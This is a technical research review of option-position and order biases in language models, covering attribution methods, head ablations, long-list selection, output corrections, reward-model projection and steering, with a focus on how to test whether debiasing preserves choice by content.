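Suppose a model is always right when the correct option is first or last, and right 60% of the time when it is second or third. Each position holds the correct option equally often. The table shows how often this model would choose each position under three patterns of error.

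| Where the wrong answers go | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to the other three options | 31.7% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
| To the other middle option | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| To the first option | 45% | 15% | 15% | 25% |

Accuracy follows the same U-shaped curve in every row, but in the first row the model favours the first and last options, in the second it favours no position, and in the third it favours only the first option.

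### How much each position contributes, layer by layer

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position in a short text contributes to the prediction of the next word. They used layer conductance, a method that fades the input in from zero vectors (α = 0) to the real text (α = 1). For token *s* at layer ℓ, it adds up

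$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_d \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, *d* is its number of entries, and *f* is the logit of the next token. The first factor is how strongly the logit responds to a change in an entry, and the second is how fast that entry changes as the text fades in. An entry that rises from 0 to 2 and moves the logit by 0.5 per unit contributes 1.0. An entry that rises from 0 to 4 but moves the logit by 0.05 per unit contributes 0.2.

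To separate the effect of position from that of wording, the researchers moved a ten-word window along each text one word at a time, so that every word they counted appeared once in each of the ten positions. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B on eight texts and a scrambled copy of one.

If all positions mattered equally, the last two words would receive 20% of the total. They received about 30–40% in the early layers, and their share grew with depth until the last word received nearly all of the total in the final layer. The share of the first two words peaked in the early layers, at only a little over 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and then settled at a lower level. In Phi-2 it stayed low throughout. When the researchers repeated the test with 50-word windows, the middle positions showed a clearer dip.

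Recency rises with depth partly because of what the method measures. A transformer computes the next token's logit only from the last token's final residual stream, so no other position can have any conductance at that point. Before then, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the last one, and its effect is then counted as the last token's conductance, wherever the information came from. In Olmo, for example, the choice between options reached the last token at layer 24 of 32. From that layer on, this measure would show strong recency even if the model had chosen the first option. The rise therefore doesn't mean that later layers favour the last option.

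The curves were almost identical for all the texts, including the scrambled one, with correlations above 0.99. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from the model and doesn't depend on the content. The correlations are convincing evidence of this for recency, but they are weaker evidence for the small advantage of early words, because a high peak shared by all the curves can produce such correlations by itself.

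Function words, such as "the" and "of", had a stronger recency effect than content words, such as nouns and verbs, through most of the layers. Content words had a stronger primacy effect. Both differences disappeared in the final layer, as they must if the last position receives everything. With 50-word windows, the differences were significant only in early layers. A single position curve may therefore not fit every token of an option. For example, an option's letter and its text could have different curves. The study doesn't test this, because it covers only next-word prediction in ordinary prose.

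### Removing the heads that copy what came next

Induction heads are attention heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a prompt contains "B T" and later another "B", an induction head attends to "T", which makes "T" a more likely continuation. Because these heads use the order of a list to retrieve items from it, two related studies tested whether they cause serial-position effects.

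Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 models and tracked their attention during training. In models trained on Wikipedia text, heads near the input mostly showed primacy and recency. Heads near the output showed recency and contiguity, a preference for items close to the earlier occurrence of the current token. When the researchers scaled the positional encoding by factors from 0 to 2, larger factors generally produced stronger recency in the induction heads. Without any positional encoding, the induction heads showed no recency, but several other heads still showed weak recency, possibly because of the causal mask.

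To test the effect on output, the researchers gave the models 500 tokens in random order, then repeated the middle one. The trained models gave extra probability to the token that had followed it in the list. Zeroing the induction heads, about 5% of all heads, eliminated this contiguity effect. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers, as a control, had a much smaller effect.

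Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, averaging over 5,000 random orders. They chose the random control heads from outside the top 300 by induction score. The table shows the probability that the instruction-tuned models assigned to the token that followed the repeated one. Removing a single random head barely changes the model.

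| Model | One random head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

Removing induction heads reduced the effect in the three models that showed it, while removing random heads increased it. The control was less clear in the base version of Gemma, where removing 100 induction heads lowered the probability from 7.1% to 0.2%, but removing 100 random heads lowered it almost as much, to 0.5%.

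Bajaj and colleagues also had models repeat lists of 14 letters after seeing solved examples. The instruction-tuned Llama correctly continued from one letter to the next 98% of the time when unchanged, 90% with 50 random heads removed, and 28% with 50 induction heads removed. With 100 heads removed, it did so 21% of the time when the heads were random and 12% when they were induction heads, so general damage explains most of the loss at that point.

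Neither study traces primacy or recency to induction heads. Mistry and colleagues report that ablation eliminated contiguity but not the advantages at the ends of the list. In the larger models, removing either induction heads or random heads often strengthened recency, and Bajaj and colleagues leave open which heads produce it. These results give no reason to start with induction heads when trying to remove a preference for the last option.

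Induction heads could still cause a different bias in prompts with solved examples. Each example contains "Answer:" followed by a letter, so when the prompt ends with "Answer:", an induction head would attend to the earlier letters. This might explain how models copied the examples' letter on NonsenseQA, although neither ablation study tested multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing from a growing list

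*Overwhelmed by Choice* tested how models choose from lists of 5 to 160 candidates. The tasks included picking the right passage for a question (HotpotQA) and the right diagnosis for a hospital patient (MIMIC). The right candidate was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, but the models' choices moved towards the start as the list grew. The table shows which fifth of the list the models chose from on MIMIC with 160 candidates.

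| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

All three models chose least often from the end of the list, so their choices don't follow a U-shaped curve. They still preferred early candidates when the numbering was reversed, which suggests that the preference comes from the candidates' order rather than their labels.

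Accuracy also fell as the number of candidates grew. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 95.3% with five candidates to 62.2% with 160, and Phi-4-mini from 88.0% to 28.7%. Prompt length explains little of this. Adding 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without changing the candidates raised Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA by 1.5 points and lowered it on MIMIC by 8.5. Larger models also lost accuracy on long lists. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% on MIMIC with five candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

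In another experiment, the researchers identified the model's favourite wrong candidate, then inserted the right one at different positions in the list. The later the right candidate appeared, the less probability it received and the more often the model kept its earlier favourite. Stronger models sometimes recovered slightly at the last positions. The researchers describe early preferences as hard to overturn, but a simple bonus for early candidates would give the same results without the model settling on one early and failing to reconsider. The experiment compares separate runs on different prompts, and in each run the model answers only after it has processed the whole list.

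Such a bonus could have more effect in a longer list without growing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the right candidate's average lead over the best wrong one on HotpotQA fell from 0.57 log-probability per token with five candidates to −0.10 with 160. When the content signal is that weak, a bonus too small to change the answer in a short list can determine it, as position did in the choices between nearly equal gambles.

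The models' attention didn't match their choices. With 80 candidates on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini attended more to later candidates, yet both favoured early ones. So the models weren't simply picking the candidate they attended to most. Attention heads could still cause the bias. If the figures combine many heads, they could hide a single head that selects early candidates. Attention to a candidate can also lower its score instead of raising it, depending on what the head copies. The researchers present their findings as patterns of behaviour and don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

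Splitting long lists into small groups, or combining answers from several random orders, weakened the preference for early candidates and raised accuracy by about 20 points when there were 160 candidates. Step-by-step reasoning also raised accuracy but hardly reduced this preference.

### Which of several conflicting texts the model relies on

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from inside the model on a task closer to an opinion question. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, they gave models several texts that disagreed. Some cases had one right answer, while others required a balanced summary, for example of views on whether to extend the school day.

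They compared the residual stream at the last token of the full prompt, *c*, with the residual streams from prompts that contained only one of the texts, *aᵢ*. With μ as the average of the single-text vectors, the leaning towards text *i* is the cosine

$$b_i = \frac{(c-\mu)\cdot(a_i-\mu)}{\lVert c-\mu\rVert\,\lVert a_i-\mu\rVert}$$

If a model drew equally on all the texts, *c* should not lean systematically towards any of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *c* leaned towards the first text in every layer, and the pattern was similar in GPT-OSS-20B. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bias is already present in the model's representations before it writes the answer.

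Part of this leaning may come from the comparison itself. The text in a single-text prompt always comes first, so only the first text keeps its position in the full prompt. Every other text moves to a later position, where its tokens can also attend to the texts before it. The full prompt could therefore resemble the prompt with only the first text, even if the model gave that text no extra weight.

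The researchers also estimated how much each text contributed to the model's summary. They removed texts in different combinations and measured how much this lowered the probability that a second, smaller model assigned to the summary. The table shows the first text's share of the contribution for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This text was labelled "Evidence 1".

| Type of conflict | Texts per question | Evidence 1 | Evidence 1 after shuffling |
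|---|---|---|---|
| Different people with the same name | 2.9 | 69.0% | 59.0% |
| Different levels of detail | 5.4 | 38.4% | 35.3% |
| Different viewpoints | 4.5 | 35.0% | 47.4% |

All these shares are well above an even split. Yang and colleagues take the last column as a sign that the preference for the first position remains after shuffling. That is right if "Evidence 1" means whichever text came first after the shuffle. If the label stayed with the original text, the figures would instead suggest that this text had the most useful content. The second model may also be biased towards early text, although human raters of the contributions agreed with the measure about as well as they agreed with each other.

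To test for a causal effect, the researchers computed the average direction from *c* to μ on a fifth of the data and added it to the residual stream while the model answered the remaining questions. In Llama, accuracy on questions about conflicting dates rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, and the summaries drew on the texts more evenly. However, a different vector, which makes the model rely more on the prompt in general, raised accuracy on the same questions to 34.7%, so much of the gain may have little to do with position. In GPT-OSS-20B, adding the *c*-to-μ direction raised accuracy on these questions by less than one percentage point.

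### What recall can explain about four options

Recall results would explain a preference among four options if the model lost track of some of them. That is plausible with 20 documents or 160 candidates, but much less so with four short options. The models that Ok and Lee tested could still repeat the options after a whole passage but answered less accurately, which suggests that a model can fail to compare options it still recalls.

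The curves also differ in shape, since recall is often better at both ends of a list, while items in long lists were chosen less often the later they appeared. The middle dip is also a poor guide to short lists, because Rahimi and colleagues found that it was clearer with 50 words than with ten. The experiments on choosing and summarising are more relevant to option bias, but they also have limits. The preference for early candidates grew with the length of the list, so the figures for 160 candidates probably overstate the preference with four. The conflicting texts were much longer than typical options, and the models answered in their own words instead of choosing a letter.

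### Why some models favour the first option and others the last

The causal mask gives early text an advantage in all these models, so it can't explain why some of them favour the last option. Training is a more likely cause. Janik tested the Pythia models, which differ mainly in size, and found primacy in all of them but recency in only some. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, had no recency effect. In an earlier release of the same models, whose training settings had varied with size, recency appeared much more consistently. Janik argues that models learn these curves from human writing, which may reflect how human memory works. The Pythia comparison supports the narrower claim that recency depends on training. Wu and colleagues' results support it too, because their small networks learned to favour the last place only when the training data rewarded it.

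Later training, such as instruction tuning, can change how a model uses order. When the last token repeated an earlier one, the base version of Mistral-7B mostly predicted the same token again, while the instruction-tuned version predicted the token that had followed the earlier occurrence. This result is about retrieval rather than preference between options, but similar training might also have produced the preference for the second answer in judges such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

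Position effects also depend on the prompt. GPT-J's recency effect disappeared when Janik inserted ten other facts about the same people between the list and the question. Similarly, a model might favour the last option when "Answer:" follows immediately, but not when long instructions come in between. Two models tested with different prompts can therefore appear to have opposite biases even if they would show the same bias on the same prompt. A fair comparison requires the same options, in the same orders, followed by the same text.

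## Whether removing the bias leaves choice by content intact

Researchers usually count an intervention against option bias as a success if the model spreads its answers more evenly across the option letters or gets more questions right. Either can happen without the model relying more on the options' content.

A model that picks one of four options at random chooses each letter about 25% of the time, so it looks unbiased on any measure that only counts letters. But when the options are rotated through all four positions, it picks the same option text every time for only about one question in 64. An edit that damages the part of a network that finds the answer could therefore even out the letter counts by making the model's answers more random.

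An intervention can raise accuracy by shifting a bias towards letters that are right more often. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, with the right answer at D in 40 of them and at A in 15. A model chooses the right answer by content in half the questions under each letter and gives one fixed letter for the rest. If that letter is A, the model scores 57.5%. If an intervention changes the letter to D, the score rises to 70%, although the model still answers only 50 questions by content. Li and Gao's edits to GPT-2 seem to be an extreme case, in which the added letter came from the answer key.

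### What a test has to include

Showing each option in every position removes the advantage of an uneven answer key, because the right answer then appears equally often under each letter. For a four-option question, the four rotations are enough. Testing all 24 orders would also reveal changes that depend on which options are next to each other.

Rotating the option texts leaves the letter A in first place, so a model that passes this test might still change its answer if the list began with B. Rotating the letters separately as well gives 16 prompts per four-option question, and each text appears once with every combination of letter and place. Unusual letter orders can lower accuracy on their own, so the edited and unedited models need to answer the same 16 prompts.

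Some models also change their answers when given exactly the same prompt again. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* measured this in three closed models on questions from five MMLU subjects. The table shows how often two answers to the same question differed.

| Model | Same order both times | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

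Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers measurably more often when the option order changed than when the same prompt was repeated. Without the repeated prompts, a researcher might have attributed its entire 21% rate of changed answers to option order.

The final test must also use different questions from those that researchers used to choose heads, directions or the strength of an edit. In a model with a thousand heads, some will look important on a small sample by chance. The edited model should also be tested on unrelated tasks, because an edit that fixes multiple-choice answers can harm the model's other output, as pruning harmed Llama-3's summaries. If the edit switches off selected heads, it should do better than switching off random heads from the same layers.

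### How often answers change and where they land

How often a model picks each letter depends on how often it chooses different text when the options are reordered, and on which letters it favours when it does. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* shows how to separate these by asking each question once in every rotation of the options. If the model chooses the same text every time, it picks each letter once, so the question adds equally to every letter's total. Only questions where the chosen text changes can make the totals uneven.

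The flip rate, FL, is the share of questions for which the chosen text changes. Let *f* be the distribution of all answers over the *K* letters, and *g* the distribution for the flipping questions alone. Then

$$f = (1-\mathrm{FL})\,\frac{1}{K} + \mathrm{FL}\cdot g$$

Subtracting 1/*K* from both sides and taking the standard deviation over the letters gives

$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = \mathrm{FL} \times \mathrm{SD}(g)$$

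SD(*g*) is the skew. Neither factor needs an answer key, so researchers can compute both for opinion surveys. The product alone can mislead, as two hypothetical models show.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 60% | 20% |
| Flipping questions' answers, A/B/C/D | 35 / 25 / 20 / 20% | 55 / 25 / 10 / 10% |
| Skew | 6.1 points | 18.4 points |
| All answers, A/B/C/D | 31 / 25 / 22 / 22% | 31 / 25 / 22 / 22% |
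| Spread of all answers | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |

The two models have identical letter counts, but Y keeps the same option text on 80% of the questions and X on only 40%. A correction could reduce the spread of X's answers to zero by distributing the inconsistent answers evenly, but X would still change its choice on 60% of the questions.

One example of a flip comes from a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini answered "A" in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. In the other three rotations, "heat" still got between 32% and 44% of the probability, and the option at A got the rest. The model's preference for the first slot was slightly stronger than its preference for the right answer.

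Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33). Part of the first relationship is arithmetic, because each question that flips produces at least one wrong answer among its *K* rotations, so the flip rate cannot exceed *K* times the error rate. With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip. The correlation was still −0.88 in four-option tests with accuracy of 75% or less, where this limit has no effect.

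Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading letters had similar probabilities. This is consistent with a bias that determines the answer when two options are nearly tied, though the study doesn't show that uncertainty causes the flips. The study also always lists A first, so the skew may reflect a preference for letters, positions or both.

### What output corrections change

The same study applied two corrections to the models' letter probabilities. PriDe divides each letter's probability by the model's estimated preference for that letter. The "reversal product" runs each question with its options in one order and in the reverse order, multiplies the two probabilities for each option's text, and picks the text with the largest product. The table covers questions with at least three options. The accuracy range is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy when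 the correct answer is placed at each letter in turn across all questions.

| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range | Accuracy | Same wrong text in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | unchanged | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

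The percentages are averages of relative changes. PriDe and the reversal product are almost equally good when judged by the accuracy range. But PriDe hardly affected how often answers flipped. It stopped flips on 3.5% of the questions and started them on 2.7%. Among questions that had flipped before, the share of answers at the letter PriDe identified as the favourite fell from 34.9% to 22.8%.

This difference also matters when ranking models. Without correction, the order of the options reversed the ranking of 15.4% of pairs of models. PriDe left that figure unchanged, while the reversal product lowered it to 10.6%.

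A control shows that PriDe's effect depends on matching each estimated preference to the right letter. In a separate comparison that included two-option questions, dividing by the estimated preferences lowered the skew by 36% and raised accuracy by 0.5 points. Dividing by the same estimates matched to the wrong letters raised the skew by 34% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

The reversal product made answers much more stable, but the model settled on a wrong option for about 39% of the questions that stopped flipping. On nine in ten of those, it had already chosen that option more often than any other before the correction, so the correction mostly strengthened the model's leading choice. The choice became more content-driven in the sense that the model picked the same text more consistently, even when that text was wrong.

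The reversal product also cannot remove every preference. It averages the scores of A with those of D, and B with C, which cancels a steady decline from A to D but not a preference for A alone. If A has an advantage of 3 and each other letter a disadvantage of 1, the averaged values for A to D are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the model now favours both A and D.

Majority voting over a fixed set of option orders needs a different test because its flip rate is zero by design. It returns the same answer text for a question whatever order the user presents, even if the underlying model answers at random.

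Edits inside the network need the same measurements as these corrections to output scores. The main results for Bias Node Pruning cover accuracy and a measure based on the total count for each letter, while those for CEDE cover accuracy under different symbols. Neither set shows whether the model chose the same text more often when that text moved to a different position.

### Why zero and mean ablation can disagree

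The effect of removing an attention head can depend on what replaces its output. Mean ablation uses the head's average output, μ, which preserves any constant bias towards a letter, while zero ablation removes that bias as well.

But a disagreement between the two methods doesn't prove that μ contains a bias. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zeroing one attention head reduced the activity of a feature for repeated words by 57%. Replacing the head's output with its average raised the activity by 7%. The average output may have supported the feature, or the zero vector may have disrupted the rest of the computation. These two results alone aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations.

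For option bias, it could help to use a third replacement that keeps the average output except for the part that directly favours one letter over another. If μ raises A by 2 and leaves the other three letters unchanged, the replacement would raise all four by 0.5. A drop in the bias would then be easier to attribute to the push towards A, because the rest of the average output stays in place. The test would still miss heads that favour A indirectly, through later components.

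The same uncertainty applies to LLaMA2-7B's 32 symbol-focused heads, where zeroing narrowed the accuracy gap between symbol sets more than mean ablation did.

### What a head's score can establish

Alam's study covers social bias and isn't evidence about option bias, but its controls apply to any attempt to remove a bias by switching off attention heads. It tests a method that selects heads that contribute more to a model's "unfair" answers, which pick a social group, than to its "fair" answers, which decline to pick one.

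Several correlational checks had suggested that the scores tracked response length, but Alam's test with short answers ruled that out. This didn't show that the heads represent unfairness, though. Among the short answers, being "unfair" coincided with naming a social group in 59 of 60 cases, so a head that responds to the names would get nearly the same score as one that favours a group. This is an identifiability problem. If two explanations always make the same prediction on a kind of data, collecting more of it cannot help researchers distinguish them.

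A component associated with "A" answers might respond to the letter, the first position or uncertainty about the answer. The letter and position coincide in an ordinary list, and in Li and Gao's question set every "A" answer was also wrong. Telling these explanations apart requires both shuffling the letters across positions and including questions whose correct answer is A.

Even a head with a well-chosen score needs a causal test. Alam switched off ten selected heads in each model and compared the effect with that of switching off each of ten random sets. Each random set replaced every selected head with another from the same layer, because a head's depth alone can affect how much damage its removal does. The table excludes random sets whose removal made the model produce too much unusable text.

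| Model | Unfair answers, unchanged | Selected heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 76.2% | 77.5% | 64.1% to 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8% | 79.5% | 60.3% to 88.6% |

The selected heads had no effect clearly different from that of the random sets. A single random set would have been a poor control because, as the ranges show, it could have lowered or raised the rate substantially. Even ten sets are few for a rank test. If the selected heads ranked above all ten, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 11, or about 9%. Lowering it to 5% requires 19 random sets.

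Alam also checked that the experiment could detect an effect by turning off heads selected for the opposite reason, that they contributed more to fair answers. In this positive control, 21 fair answers across the two models became unfair and no unfair answers became fair. A study of option bias could use heads already known to carry the choice as its positive control.

An intervention can look successful because it breaks the model's output. Switching off heads in Llama under another version of the selection rule seemed to lower the rate of unfair answers by 12.7 points, but Alam excluded the result because 31% of the responses fitted neither category.

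The usual way of scoring multiple-choice questions can hide this kind of damage. It takes the most probable of A, B, C and D, so a model always seems to give an answer, even if the four letters together have only 1% of the probability. Reporting the total probability of the four letters before and after an edit would reveal the damage.

### Removing position from reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove position information from five reward models. Reward models score responses, and developers use the scores to train other language models. The researchers had each model score possible answers to four-option questions, placing the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn.

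They used separate questions to find the directions to remove. For each position, they averaged the final-layer vectors for right answers there and subtracted the average for right answers elsewhere. After making the four resulting directions *p* perpendicular to one another, they removed them from each vector *h*:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \sum_k (p_k \cdot h)\,p_k$$

If *h* extends 3 units along one of these directions, the projection sets that part to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to all four directions unchanged. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, in percentage points, before and after the projection. GSM8K-MC is a set of school mathematics questions. The last column gives accuracy on the unrelated task, choosing between ordinary responses on RewardBench2.

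| Reward model | GSM8K-MC spread | MMLU spread | RewardBench2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 → 4.3 | 15.0 → 7.7 | 26.4% → 24.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 → 16.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 | 69.8% → 69.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 → 6.4 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 85.4% → 85.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 → 7.9 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 79.8% → 79.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 → 7.7 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 89.4% → 89.4% |

The three Skywork models barely changed on MMLU, where they had little bias to remove. Skywork-Llama-8B had a clear bias on the mathematics questions, and the projection didn't reduce it. AllenAI-Llama-8B improved on both benchmarks and lost less than one point on RewardBench2. This result is modest, but the model mostly kept its ability to judge other responses.

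DeBERTa shows by far the largest reduction, but it provides the weakest evidence that choice by content survived. A model that ignores both content and position would also have almost no spread in accuracy across positions, and DeBERTa showed little ability to recognise good responses even before the projection. In another test in the same study, the unmodified model preferred a correct mathematics solution to a wrong one only 49.5% of the time. On RewardBench2, it scored good responses an average of 0.005 higher than bad ones. After the projection, it scored them an average of 0.016 lower.

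A further test helps explain the small effects in stronger models. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, a simple classifier could predict position from the final-layer vectors with a score of 0.935, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After Fein and colleagues removed one direction, the score fell to 0.524. Yet the full projection lowered the spread on GSM8K-MC only from 7.8 to 6.4 points. Position may affect an earlier comparison between the options and so change an answer's apparent quality, which removing position information from the final layer wouldn't undo.

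The labels stayed in alphabetical order, so the four directions could represent letters as well as positions. Fein and colleagues also tested lists without letters, where only position bias is possible. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics questions still differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last. Removing a direction computed for such lists reduced the difference to 19.1 points. For DeBERTa on MMLU, the difference fell only from 19.1 to 18.2 points.

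### Steering against misleading cues

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, used a similar method against misleading cues in the prompt. The cues included a wrong answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant fact, and a false record of the model's own earlier answer. They did not include option position, because the benchmark's test of position bias asks a model to judge two responses and doesn't fit the study's multiple-choice format.

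They took questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, added the cue, and compared cases where the model followed it with cases where it did not. They subtracted the difference between the two groups' average internal vectors at the last token in every layer. They computed this direction on some datasets and tested it on another. The table shows the results for five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

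| Model | Induced errors corrected | Correct answers kept | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.1% | 94.8% | 3.9 |
| OLMo | 15.7% | 92.8% | 2.2 |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 97.7% | 6.3 |
| Mistral | 13.2% | 90.4% | 1.4 |
| Llama | 7.4% | 96.4% | 2.1 |

The break-even ratio, calculated from the other two columns, is roughly the number of failed cues per successful cue at which the steering creates as many errors as it corrects. If cues fail twice as often as they succeed on Mistral, the steering creates more errors than it corrects. Gupta and colleagues required a model to keep at least 90% of its correct answers when they chose the strength of the intervention, so that retention level is not an independent finding.

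Their controls are still stronger than those of most studies of option bias. Steering along random directions at the same strength corrected less than 5% of the induced errors, so the effect is specific to the chosen direction. On the same questions without a cue, the steered models kept 94% to 98% accuracy, compared with 99% under the random directions. Steering along the chosen direction therefore slightly lowers accuracy even when there is no bias to correct.

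These directions may not help with option-position bias. Even two cues that both suggest an answer can have very different directions. In Llama, the directions for the user's suggestion and the false earlier answer had a cosine of −0.25, so they were partly opposed. Finding a direction for position would require a separate experiment that shuffles the letters independently of the positions.

### Choices without a correct answer

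Preferences have no correct answer, but researchers can still check whether a choice follows the text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* does this by reanalyzing data from a study of "AI–AI bias" by Laurito and colleagues, in which five language models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions. Each pair appeared in both orders. If a model picked the same description both times, the reanalysis counts the choice as decided by content. If it picked the same position both times, the choice counts as decided by order.

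Every pair decided by order gives one vote to each description. Let *p* be the share of pairs decided by order, and *c* the share of the remaining pairs in which the model-written text wins. The overall share of votes for model-written text is then

$$s = (1-p)\,c + \frac{p}{2}$$

A strong position bias therefore pulls *s* towards 50%, whichever text the selector prefers on content. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions against human ones, order decided 72% of the pairs, compared with 26% in the comparison runs. Among the pairs decided by content, its descriptions received a share about 2 points above the average. Across all pairs, they received 63% of the votes, almost 20 points below the comparison average, which could be mistaken for a bias against its own writing.

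By the formula, that share is about 96%, since (0.63 − 0.36) / 0.28 = 0.96. The reanalysis says position pulls the share down from 0.83, but that number matches the average of the comparison runs and is inconsistent with the other figures if it is meant to be Llama's own content-based share.

The original finding that models favour model-written text still holds. All five selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Removing the pairs decided by order changed individual results by up to 42 points but showed no general tendency for models to favour their own writing. So a content-based preference can persist alongside a strong position bias, and averaging over both orders can make that preference look much weaker than it is.

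The split between content and order can overstate the role of content. A selector that answers at random picks the same description twice in half of the pairs, and the method counts all of those pairs as decided by content. The split can also vary between runs of the same comparison. GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day.

Llama may also have mild preferences in the pairs where order decided its choice. If it had none, 63% is a fair summary of its preference for its own text, but if it would have favoured its own text there as often as elsewhere, 96% is the better figure. An intervention that removed only the position bias could help decide between the two figures by showing which text the model chooses when order no longer determines its choice.

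Judging such an intervention would require two checks. Choices that already followed the same text in both orders should stay the same, because the position bias didn't determine them. Choices that used to depend on the order should become more consistent, but consistency alone wouldn't show that they reflect a preference the model already had, because the edit might have introduced a new rule, such as always choosing the longer description. Comparing several edits would help, since an existing preference should appear under all of them.
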